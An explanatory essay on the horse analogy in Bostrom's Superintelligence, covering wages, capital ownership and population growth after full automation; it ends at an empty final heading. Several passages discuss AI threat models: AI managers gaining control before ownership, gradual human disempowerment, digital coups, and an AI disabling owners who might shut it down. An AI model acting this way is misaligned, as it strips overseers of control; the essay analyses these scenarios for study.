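# Nick Bostrom on horses, capital and a retired humanity

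## What happened to horses, and why it might happen to workers

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who has written mainly about the long-term prospects of humanity. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that far exceed people in general intelligence, and most of it concerns the control problem, which is how to ensure that such a machine does what its makers or owners want. In Chapter 11, Bostrom asks what people would live on if machines did almost every job better and more cheaply. He compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States collapsed once engines could do their work, and then looks for differences that might spare people the same fate. In a later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that humanity has come through safely and asks whether people with no work to do could live well.

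The chapter is about multipolar scenarios, in which several superintelligent powers compete and none controls the world. The alternative is a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level that can solve the world's main coordination problems. Under a singleton, the outcome depends almost entirely on what that power wants. Bostrom argues on page 159 that competition between several powers limits what can happen, so economics, game theory and evolutionary theory become useful. He begins on page 160 with a lightly regulated economy in which property is secure and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly.

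Bostrom credits this kind of model to the American economist Robin Hanson, known for his work on emulations, digital minds that copy the working structure of particular human brains. *Superintelligence 17*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the chapter, describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely. Bostrom explains in an endnote on page 286 that he chose his own starting point because it is easiest to analyze with standard economic theory, not because he thinks it the most likely or most desirable. A reader who expects heavy regulation, or a single power in control, can therefore accept every step of the horse argument without expecting the outcome it describes.

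### From complement to substitute

Economists call a tool a complement when it raises the value of a worker's labour, and a substitute when it replaces that labour. Ploughs and carriages were complements to horses because they needed something to pull them, which made a horse worth more. Cars and tractors were substitutes because they needed no horse. Bostrom argues on page 161 that a technology can start as a complement and later become a substitute. Machinery has so far complemented human labour on the whole, and average wages have risen in large part for that reason, but technology also complemented horses for a long time before it replaced them.

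Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution who took up the subject after reading Bostrom, points out that railways took long-distance haulage away from horses but still increased the demand for them, because traffic grew so much that short trips to and from the line more than made up the loss. For decades, people who had expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace the horse seemed wrong. Lowenstein puts the turning point at around 1920, when engines could do almost anything a horse could, though farms still needed paved roads, trucks and combine harvesters before they could give up their animals. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes an assurance to farmers, in a 1915 tractor sales booklet, that they would always have to keep some horses.

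The difference was that engines could now do more of the horse's work. When a machine takes over one task, workers can move to others, which may pay better than before, but if machines take over every task, workers have nothing to move to. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, describes the same two forces in human labour markets: machines replace workers in some tasks and increase demand for them in the tasks that remain. He argues that people who worried about machines in the past misjudged which force would prevail because they overlooked the second. He thinks it possible, though not inevitable, that progress will erode that extra demand. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to remain complements to human workers permanently. His example is a doctor whose real work is to be a friend, coach and persuader to rich patients. Cowen is in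 effect betting that machines will never be better and cheaper than humans in virtually all jobs, as Bostrom's premise supposes.

The comparison with horses is much older than Bostrom's book. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, was using it by 1966, according to tim h, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used it to argue that rising output per worker doesn't prove that workers are safe. As tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises every year, so the remaining horses seem more productive. Similarly, calls per telephone operator rise as the number of operators falls, and become infinite when the last one leaves.

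Leontief argued in 1982 that computers broke with the past because they took over functions of the nervous system, while earlier machines had replaced muscle (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the farm horse's had. He had also pointed out in 1979 that people, unlike horses, can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Bostrom would later return to this difference.

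### A wage that does not pay for the feed

An employer who can rent a machine for one dollar an hour will not pay a person two dollars for the same work. If anyone can copy machine workers cheaply, suppliers will keep adding them until competition drives the price of the work, and therefore the human wage, down to the cost of running one more machine.

Let $c$ be the machine's cost, $w$ the human wage and $s$ the subsistence income, which is the minimum a person needs to survive and raise enough children to replace the parents, all measured per hour of work. Then $w$ cannot stay above $c$, and $c$ can fall below $s$, since $c$ depends on chips and electricity while $s$ depends on food and shelter. Once $c$ drops below $s$, a worker with no other income starves. Bostrom says explicitly on page 161 that the danger includes death, not only pay cuts and retraining. In an endnote on page 287,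 he grants that an employer might still find it profitable to hire a person at, say, one cent an hour, but nobody can live on that wage.

The endnote bears on a familiar reply from trade theory. By the principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not make labour worthless, and reports that horses were one of the most common objections, since they too must have had a comparative advantage in something. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, explains why this did not save their jobs. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began, and fell below two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage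 at which all of them could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Lowenstein explains that feed cost so much because growing it took land that had better uses. People were fond of horses, but not enough to set aside that much land for them.

From nearly the same premise as Bostrom's, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder result. He supposes that computers can do all valuable work if they get enough computing power, or compute. The amount of any task that gets done is

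$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute that goes into the task, and $\alpha$ is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. As compute grows without limit, machines take over every task that growth depends on. A worker is then worth the compute he or she saves. Wages stay positive but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for one human brain and $10^{54}$ for all the computers the economy might eventually run. Eight billion brains come to about $10^{28}$ at most.

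Yet in this model total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative slice of the workforce left to set up a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so that a tenth of the workers produce a tenth of the output, and the people in the zone would produce as much as they used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, the move cannot raise total output, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. This holds for workers as a group, but an individual can still lose heavily when a machine takes over the last task that needed their skill.

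Horses could not have set up a zone without tractors, because they would have needed pasture. Restrepo says his proof works for workers if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but breaks down if a workers' zone without machines must compete with the machines for something else, such as land or energy. He expects limited damage, since AGI would also help to expand those supplies, and wages and land rents taken together would still rise. But rents go to landowners, and plenty of workers own no land. Bostrom also assumes very efficient machines whose price falls to a tiny running cost. In Restrepo's model, compute always has another valuable use, which keeps up the price of human work that saves compute. The history of horses supports Bostrom on land, but it can't show how strongly machines would compete for the land and energy that people need.

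### Counting the horses

Bostrom writes on pages 161 and 162 that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915, 2 million by the early 1950s, and just under 10 million in a recent count. He is right that the population fell steeply and then partly recovered, but each number needs correcting.

The figure of 26 million includes mules. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) lists 26,493,000 horses and mules together for 1915, while a 1944 notice in a Utah newspaper gives 21,431,000 for horses alone on farms at the start of 1915. That leaves about five million mules, close to the 4,954,000 that *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927) reports for 1919. The error has little effect on the argument, since tractors replaced mules too.

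Bostrom's figure of two million horses is too low for the early 1950s. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives 7.0 million horses and mules in 1951, 5.4 million in 1953 and 3.3 million in 1958. If mules made up the same share as in 1944, there were about 3.9 million horses in 1953 and 2.4 million in 1958, so Bostrom's figure would fit the end of the decade better.

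He also writes that owners sold many of the obsolete animals to meatpackers, for dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. This happened mostly late in the decline. By Csorba's figures, only 6% of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1940 went to slaughter for animal food. The number slaughtered peaked in 1952 at more than 357,000, about 40% of that year's losses. Before the Second World War, the population shrank mainly because farmers did not replace the animals they lost. Frame, writing in 1927, blamed prices, which were the lowest since the Civil War relative to other goods. *Time* magazine reported in the mid-1920s that the Department of Agriculture was advising farmers to breed more mares.

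The recovery is harder to measure. Bostrom's source is a study by the American Horse Council, a lobbying organisation, which estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2003. Kilby notes that the Council has an interest in large numbers, but she judges its estimate the most complete available. The Department of Agriculture found far fewer in its 2002 census, which covered only farms with at least $1,000 of produce a year and so missed horses kept elsewhere. In a wider survey for 1999, the department estimated 5.3 million horses, mules and donkeys. Bostrom's fivefold rebound therefore compares a low figure from when only horses on farms were counted with a broad estimate of all horses. Horse numbers did recover, but by a smaller and less certain factor.

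Horse numbers have fallen again since then. The American Horse Council's estimate dropped to 7.2 million in its 2017 report, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*, and fell further in its *2023 Economic Impact Study*. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted a third fewer horses and ponies on farms than were counted in 2002. The table's figures up to 2003 come from Kilby, and the last two come from USDA and the American Horse Council.

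| Year | Animals counted | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Horses and mules | 21.5 |
| 1915 | Horses and mules | 26.5 |
| 1930 | Horses and mules | 18.9 |
| 1940 | Horses and mules | 13.9 |
| 1950 | Horses and mules | 7.6 |
| 1960 | Horses and mules | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Horses and ponies on farms | 3.6 |
| 2003 | All horses (estimate) | 9.2 |
| 2022 | Horses and ponies on farms | 2.4 |
| 2023 | All horses (estimate) | 6.65 |

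### How fast, and whether it has begun

Andy Jones uses the same history to argue about speed in *Horses*, a short talk he published in December 2025. He writes that engines improved steadily for two hundred years without displacing horses, then suddenly matched them, and 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Kilby's table shows a slower decline. The loss over those two decades was about 60%, and a fall of nearly 90% took from 1915 to 1960, roughly one human working life. Farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), and they switched from horses one job at a time. Csorba found that a third of American farms still worked horses or mules in 1956, mostly for fewer than ten days a year. The animals were most numerous in the South, where labour was cheap and small cotton and tobacco farmers could not afford tractors.

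Jones's other evidence is his own job at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he estimates was a thousandth of his cost. Jones lost a task but kept his job, and most of the questions Claude answered were ones that no human had been answering. Still, the change took only six months, much faster than any farm gave up its horses. In Restrepo's model, machines take over work gradually when compute is scarce, but if compute is plentiful and firms lack only a method that works, a wage can drop on the day the method arrives.

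One job at one company is weak evidence about the whole economy. Susskind judged in April 2026 that machines had so far created more demand for human work than they had taken away. But the number of people in work is a poor early warning. The number of horses and mules rose by five million between 1900 and 1915, when cars were already on the road. Their price was a better indicator, because by 1927 it was very low even though 21 million of the animals were still on farms. The human equivalent of that price is the wage, so if Bostrom is right, wages would fall before employment does.

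### The taste for the human-made

Horses came back as leisure animals. About four fifths of the 9.2 million in the 2003 estimate were for recreation, showing or racing, according to US Equestrian's breakdown. Bostrom explains on page 163 that economic growth let more Americans take up riding for pleasure. He sees a possible parallel for people. Rich customers might still prefer human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders, and goods made by humans, even when a machine does as well or better. A concert audience may want a performer who actually experiences the music. Others might avoid machine-made goods on religious or ideological grounds, much as some Muslims and Jews avoid forbidden foods. If fortunes grow enormously, the premium their owners pay could grow too. Bostrom does not claim to know how common such tastes would be.

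Bostrom himself points out a weakness on page 161, which is that nobody has yet made a full substitute for a horse. If a cheap device ran on hay and looked, felt, smelled and behaved like the real animal, demand for real horses would probably fall further. Leisure horses have therefore not faced the competition that human performers would face. Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" would protect workers from that competition. He imagines a machine that matches the best therapists in the world, never tires and has perfect knowledge of its patient, and he asks whether any parent would refuse a sick child better treatment because it came from a computer. He concludes that enough compute could make up for any shortfall. This is persuasive when the customer wants a result, such as a cure, but less so when a spectator wants to watch a person run, because no amount of compute turns a machine into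 a person. Restrepo's premise that compute can replicate all work leaves out such customers, and the number of jobs their preference could protect depends on how many of them there are.

A second weakness is that owners breed horses to suit demand, while people decide their own numbers. Owners let the plough teams and mules dwindle and bred riding and racing animals, so annual registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The recovery did nothing for the horses that had gone to the meatpacker. No breeder can reduce the number of people, but that also means nobody adjusts the supply of workers to fit the demand. If only singers, athletes and carers could still find customers, a large part of humanity would be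 trying to make a living in those jobs. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, some work stays with humans because so many people are available for it that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Horses also depend on owners who can afford them. In the Foundation's figures for Maryland, a third of horse owners have household incomes of $150,000 or more, against 19% of the general population. The trade suffers when money is short. National breed registrations averaged about 280,000 a year in the early 2000s, fell after the Great Recession to about 105,000 in 2019, and have recovered only slightly. A human singer in Bostrom's scenario would depend on patrons in the same way, and the patrons would have to be human, since a machine that owned property might not share the taste for human singers. Because machines would have eliminated wages, the patrons' money would have to come from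 property, and the singer's living would last only as long as they kept it.

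## How people could live on capital, and whether they could keep it

On page 161, Bostrom presents the ability to own capital as one difference between humans and horses. Capital here means machines, buildings, land, shares and anything else that earns a return. Horses owned nothing, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. The machines that drive wages down would also earn money for their owners.

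### From 30% of income to nearly all of it

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. Bostrom puts it at about 30% of world income, roughly steady over a long period. If AI counts as capital and drives wages down as he supposes, the capital share approaches 100%. He also expects output to soar because of the new machine workers, technology invented by superintelligence and, later, land gained through space colonization.

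Suppose output grows from 100 to 10,000. Capital income rises from 30 to 10,000, or 333-fold, while wages fall from 70 to almost nothing. If someone owned a thousandth of all capital and kept that fraction, their income from it would rise from 0.03 to 10. Someone who lived on wages and owned no capital would have almost no income, however high the rate of return.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why capital's share of income has stayed low until now. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Robots that need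 no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%.

This can happen even if wages hold up, as they do in Restrepo's model. Bostrom's point about capital therefore stands even if he is wrong about starvation wages, but it then matters far less who owns the capital.

### Who would receive the money

People would receive capital income roughly in proportion to what they own, and Bostrom notes that even a tiny holding could grow into a fortune. But he reports that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden have negative wealth, many of them young and middle-class with student loans or credit card debt. Trammell and Patel estimate that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth.

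The kind of asset matters too. In an endnote, Bostrom advises people to hold at least some of their capital in assets that rise with the whole economy, such as an index fund. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. About half of the poorer group's wealth is in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build or run machines. They point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might one day hold solar panels or robot factories.

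Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. Since the poor hold fewer of the assets that are likely to gain, they suggest something like 0.95. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

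People without private wealth could still have a claim on capital, for example through a funded pension scheme, whose members own part of a pool of investments. Many European schemes have no such pool and pay pensioners out of current wages, so Bostrom warns that mass unemployment could leave them without revenue unless governments made up the shortfall. He also expects some of the poor to become rich through charity, since even a very small fraction of the new fortunes would be a large sum.

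Finally, people can act politically, which is the other main difference Bostrom sees between humans and horses. A government could tax private profits, or sell public land that had risen in value, and pay its citizens a pension. This works best in countries where the capital is located. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been catching up by combining cheap labour with imported machinery, and that full automation would stop this from working. Natural resources would not make up for the loss soon, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

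### Checking the pension sum

Bostrom has an answer for citizens of poor countries. He writes on page 163 that even a single country should be able to give everyone in the world a generous living wage, at no greater proportional cost than many countries now bear for foreign aid. His endnote on page 287 gives the arithmetic. A pension of \$90,000 a year for 7 billion people would cost \$630 trillion, which was ten times world output at the time. Output had grown about nineteenfold over the twentieth century. Two more centuries of such growth would multiply it by $19^2 = 361$, and the pension would then cost

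$$\frac{630}{63 \times 361} \approx 2.8\%$$

of world output, or about 3%, as he says.

The sum is correct, but it has the whole world paying 3%, while the main text has one country paying the much smaller fraction that goes on aid. Suppose that aid is 0.3% of national income and that the country produces a fifth of world output. World output $W$, in trillions of dollars, would then have to satisfy

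$$0.003 \times 0.2 \times W = 630,$$

which gives $W = 1{,}050{,}000$. That is nearly 17,000 times the level when Bostrom wrote, and 46 times the level that his endnote reaches after two centuries. At nineteenfold growth per century it would take about 330 years. A much less generous pension of \$9,000 would still need output to grow about 1,700-fold.

Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion to fit centuries of growth into a short time, so the claim in the main text could still come true. But the claim depends on that explosion, and the two centuries of ordinary growth in the endnote fall well short of what it describes. The endnote's calculation also assumes a constant population.

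### A larger fortune and a smaller share

So far we have assumed that every owner earns the same return. On page 165, Bostrom doubts that people could earn as much as machines, because an investor with both money and skill can do better than one who has only money. Machines would have more skill, so their share of the economy would approach 100% unless the control problem were completely solved. In that case, a person could have a machine manage her savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest, and she would earn what the machine earns.

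Suppose people start with wealth of 90 that grows at 5% a year, and machines with wealth of 10 that grows at 10%. The machines catch up after about 47 years. After a century, human wealth has grown about 131-fold, to roughly 11,800, but machine wealth has reached about 137,800, and the human share is

$$\frac{90 \times 1.05^{100}}{90 \times 1.05^{100} + 10 \times 1.10^{100}} \approx 8\%.$$

The size of the gap decides how long this takes. If the machines earned 6%, they would need about 230 years to catch up.

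Unequal returns are already common among human investors. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010 because they could hire better managers and reach more investments. By contrast, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will stay fixed. This would protect people against machines only if the advisers faithfully served their clients, which is again the control problem.

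Ownership can also shift gradually without anyone breaking a law. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners of the automated economy pay no tax on their profits and reinvest them, until they hold nearly 70% of the country's capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that inequality among a country's people is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take such profits.

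For people who were 131 times richer, having a small share of total wealth would not matter for most manufactured goods, since machines would make them cheaply. Land and energy would be harder to afford, because other bidders would be richer still. In the example, total wealth grows about 1,500-fold. If the price of land rose as fast, human wealth would buy less than a tenth of the land it could buy at the start. Families that owned their land could keep it, but tenants would be in trouble. These problems might come late, because Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to take most of the world's income only when solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the planet.

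### Losing control without a theft

Bostrom's modestly good news, that human wealth could grow even if nobody solves the control problem, holds only while the machines respect property. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Bostrom cites in an endnote on page 287, points out how long that might have to last. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person who hopes to live for another 50 years needs it to stay orderly through 50,000 years of its own politics. With a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each of those years, the chance of escape is

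$$(1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The result depends on counting risk in digital years. Some causes of catastrophe would develop more slowly, because faster thinking does not speed up physical processes. If only the 50 calendar years counted, the chance of escaping catastrophe would be 99.5%. But digital coups and changes of law, which are what shareholders have to fear, could happen at digital speed. Bostrom concludes that people would need a more stable digital order, perhaps a singleton that gradually made itself more stable. That would no longer be a multipolar scenario.

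The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners could lose their position even if nobody robs them. He compares them with landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Factories and railways needed huge investment, so the aristocrats should have been perfectly placed to benefit. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, in many countries without violence.

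Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable capital shifted from farmland to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms whose founders kept much of the ownership. Landlords knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they could not charge its full value in rent. Index fund investors would have a similar problem, because the fund holds established companies and misses many new ones. If newcomers capture just 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than 50% in each round, and even at 50% their share would fall below 1% in seven rounds.

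But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats could own property. If AIs cannot, the gains have to go to some human, at least on paper. Millidge replies that managers usually have more power than shareholders because they know what is happening inside the company, so AI managers could be in control long before they owned anything. He also accepts that most people might live far better than they do today while their share shrinks towards zero. His comparison therefore gives much more reason to worry about people losing power than about them becoming poor.

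Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that human influence over all three rests partly on human participation, so it can weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought, even without a sudden takeover. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result with states that live on oil revenue and so lose the incentive to look after their people. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services while giving their citizens little say in government. That makes them a more useful precedent for a retired humanity, which could also be provided for without being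 in charge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while human control erodes. If the erosion damaged the institutions that pay for and build AI, progress might slow. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is unsure how such a scenario would end. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that if a small group of people owned a vast machine economy but neither produced anything nor made its decisions, their property might not be respected. But he added that keeping them alive would be very cheap.

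### Whether the law would protect retired people

Robin Hanson had already given a reason to think people could keep their capital. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among robots to retiring in a foreign country, where the neighbours' values would matter little as long as they respected property. He argues that people who can no longer compete with robots should likewise want robots that obey the law. If the robots settle their own disputes under the same law that protects humans, the humans' "retirement income" could support them comfortably for a very long time.

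In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would have reason to respect the property of humans, even idle ones. He compares the humans to Alaska, which has about \$1 trillion of wealth outside federal hands. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards, and that AIs would have the same reason to hold back. The argument requires that AIs be allowed to own things, that no single AI be strong enough to ignore the rest, and that AIs not coordinate so well that they could rob humans and still trust one another. Assadi's worst case is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far more powerful society arrived suddenly and shared no legal system with the inhabitants. He thinks a gradual arrival of AI would be much safer.

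*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, also argues that AIs should have rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, but for another reason. Under present law, they argue, an AI whose goals differ from its owner's expects to be shut down or reprogrammed, so each side does best by disabling the other first. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade, and each would gain more from future trade than from disabling the other. This works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, which did not save the horses' jobs, so Assadi's argument offers more to people whose only income comes from their property.

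Both proposals carry a risk. Once AIs may own property, the capital that leaks away from humans, as Millidge describes, can go directly to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects AIs to end up with all the capital even if they respect every human claim. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to a similar worry, that AIs could come to control a large part of the economy, by arguing that governments can redistribute income and that humans will still have the vote. That response depends on politics, where *Gradual Disempowerment* finds human influence weakest.

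### Sharing out the capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. Redistribution should become easier in one way, since the state would no longer need to reward hard work. But robot factories could be built anywhere, so investors could favor countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement.

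Trammell and Patel's essay drew many replies in early 2026. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht objected that a labour share of zero is a knife-edge case. Until then workers still need capital, so a tax that discourages investment would hurt them. This is a good reason not to introduce the tax too early. Others preferred to tax consumption, which Trammell and Patel consider largely equivalent in its effect on growth, although it does not change who owns capital. A consumption tax could also miss much of the economy in a later stage described by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

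Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises but rejects the premises, including that humans remain the main owners and that property rights last forever. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and who likened relying on human property law to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. If people kept control, Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and he does not mind if somebody else owns a galaxy.

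Trammell and Patel suggested that people without economic power might keep political influence because they could still do damage, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit replied that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would then have a reason to want fewer people at large. His objection is convincing, so democracy would need some other support.

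In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, note that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly. This shows that such support can last, though the elderly vote, and the workers who pay for it expect to grow old themselves. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, because people depend on the state to keep paying. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares. For the most control, they imagine machines that citizens could switch off, much as workers can now strike.

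Growiec and colleagues also favour universal basic capital, or a basic income paid from capital taxes and tied to capital income. They expect computers and robots to remain scarcer than the software that runs on them, so most income would go to the owners of that hardware. Income from a share in the hardware would therefore keep pace with the economy, unlike a fixed payment. Each person would still receive less if the number of people grew faster than that income.

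## How population growth could make the owners poor

Until page 163 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that the population stays constant. He then asks what happens if it grows. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. In a Malthusian condition, average income is at subsistence level. If income rises above that level, more children survive and each person's share shrinks again. If it falls below, deaths exceed births until the survivors have enough.

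Bostrom thinks people lived roughly like this for most of history. When a plague or war freed land, the survivors ate better and raised more children, until their descendants were as poor as before. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* gives the example of the Black Death, which raised living standards in late medieval Europe. Output has grown too fast for population to keep up only since the Industrial Revolution.

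A historian's critique, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), objects that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began. It argues that farmers were still spreading onto new land when industry changed production, so the Malthusian long run is too distant to matter much. By Bostrom's own figures, population grew a thousandfold over 9,000 years, which means it doubled every 900 years and the average couple raised about 2.05 children to adulthood. People could have been close to subsistence throughout while slowly gaining land and better tools, but such slow growth is a poor guide to the next century.

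### Why low birth rates might not last

Women in rich countries now have fewer children than women in poor ones, the opposite of what Malthus would lead us to expect. Bostrom lists fertility rates of 0.79 children per woman in Singapore and 1.58 in the European Union, both below the rate of about 2.1 that would keep a population level. Eden and Kuruc (2024) write in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* that world population should peak later this century and then decline.

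Bostrom allows for such a decline but regards the modern age as a brief exception. For early humans, a sex drive was enough to produce many children. Birth control broke that link, so natural selection now favours people who directly want large families. Culture can raise birth rates faster than genetic change can. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. He concludes that if present conditions did not change, Malthus would eventually be proved right.

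Suppose 1% of people belong to groups whose couples raise four children, while all other couples raise 1.5. World population falls by more than half in four generations. By the fifth generation the large-family groups are in the majority, and by the seventh world population is larger than at the start. A long decline in population is therefore compatible with Bostrom's argument.

But this assumes that the children stay. If half of them left and had small families like everyone else, the groups would stop growing and world population would shrink towards a twentieth of its original size. The title of a research note listed in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* makes the same point, that passing on fertility from parents to children does not guarantee long-term growth. The Hutterites could lose six out of every nine children and still grow, and they have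 in fact grown despite many defections. Nobody knows whether such groups can keep their children from leaving and continue to have large families for centuries while the world around them changes. Bostrom leaves out this difficulty by assuming that present conditions continue.

### Copies in minutes

Digital minds could multiply much faster than people. Growing from one mind to eight billion takes 33 doublings. People who doubled their numbers every 30 years would need about a thousand years, but software that doubled every ten minutes would need five and a half hours, given enough hardware. Bostrom expects copies to fill the available hardware very quickly, and their income would then fall to the cost of running them.

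Moving into space would only delay this. If a civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed, its volume grows with the cube of time, so it increases a thousandfold between the hundredth and thousandth years. A population that doubles every 30 years grows about a billionfold in the same period. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, quotes an older essay in which Bostrom says that even rapid space colonization could not keep up with emulations that bred freely.

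Human owners lose from population growth if their own descendants multiply, or if new digital minds gain a claim on the owners' property. A huge number of poor digital minds would not in itself make the owners poor, because it would push down wages, which owners no longer need, and push up rents, which landowners receive.

### Clans that save, spend or multiply

On page 165, Bostrom imagines clans that own property and make their own decisions about saving and having children. Some spend their capital, and their descendants have to live on wages or die. Others invest but have as many children as they can, until they are so poor that deaths almost match births and the clan grows only as fast as its resources. More careful clans grow more slowly than their capital. If capital grows 3% a year and membership grows 1%, income per member rises about sevenfold in a century.

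Redistribution can make even a clan that limits its growth poor. Suppose that subsistence costs \$1 a day and that two clans each receive \$1,000 a day from their capital. The careful clan has 100 members with \$10 each, while the fast-growing clan has 1,000 members with \$1 each. If a government pools the money and pays everyone equally, each person gets \$1.82. The fast-growing clan can now afford more children, and it grows until there are 2,000 people in all with \$1 each, twice as many poor people as before. Bostrom does not blame the poor clan's children, who had no say in being born without capital.

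This happens because the government pays per head, as it would under a basic income or universal basic capital that included every newcomer. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's guide to this part of the chapter, one reader proposes counting a person and all their copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income. A lineage that multiplied would then have to support its own members. Others reply that copies would grow different from one another and want to leave, and that most individuals would still belong to the largest and poorest lineages. The two clans show the same pattern before redistribution, when average income is \$1.82 but the median person has \$1. A debate about Hanson's forecasts, *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, is partly about whether the average or the median should count.

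If the clans keep their property, the most frugal come to own most of the economy. Suppose two equally rich clans earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. The frugal clan owns 87% of their joint wealth after a century and 98% after two. Bostrom describes the winners as misers who "own half the city and live under a bridge", and says they might not start spending their savings for billions of years. The other clan isn't poor, because its wealth has grown about 140-fold in the two centuries. Its members are in trouble only if their numbers grow as fast as their wealth, or if they have to bid against the misers for land.

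### Too poor to work

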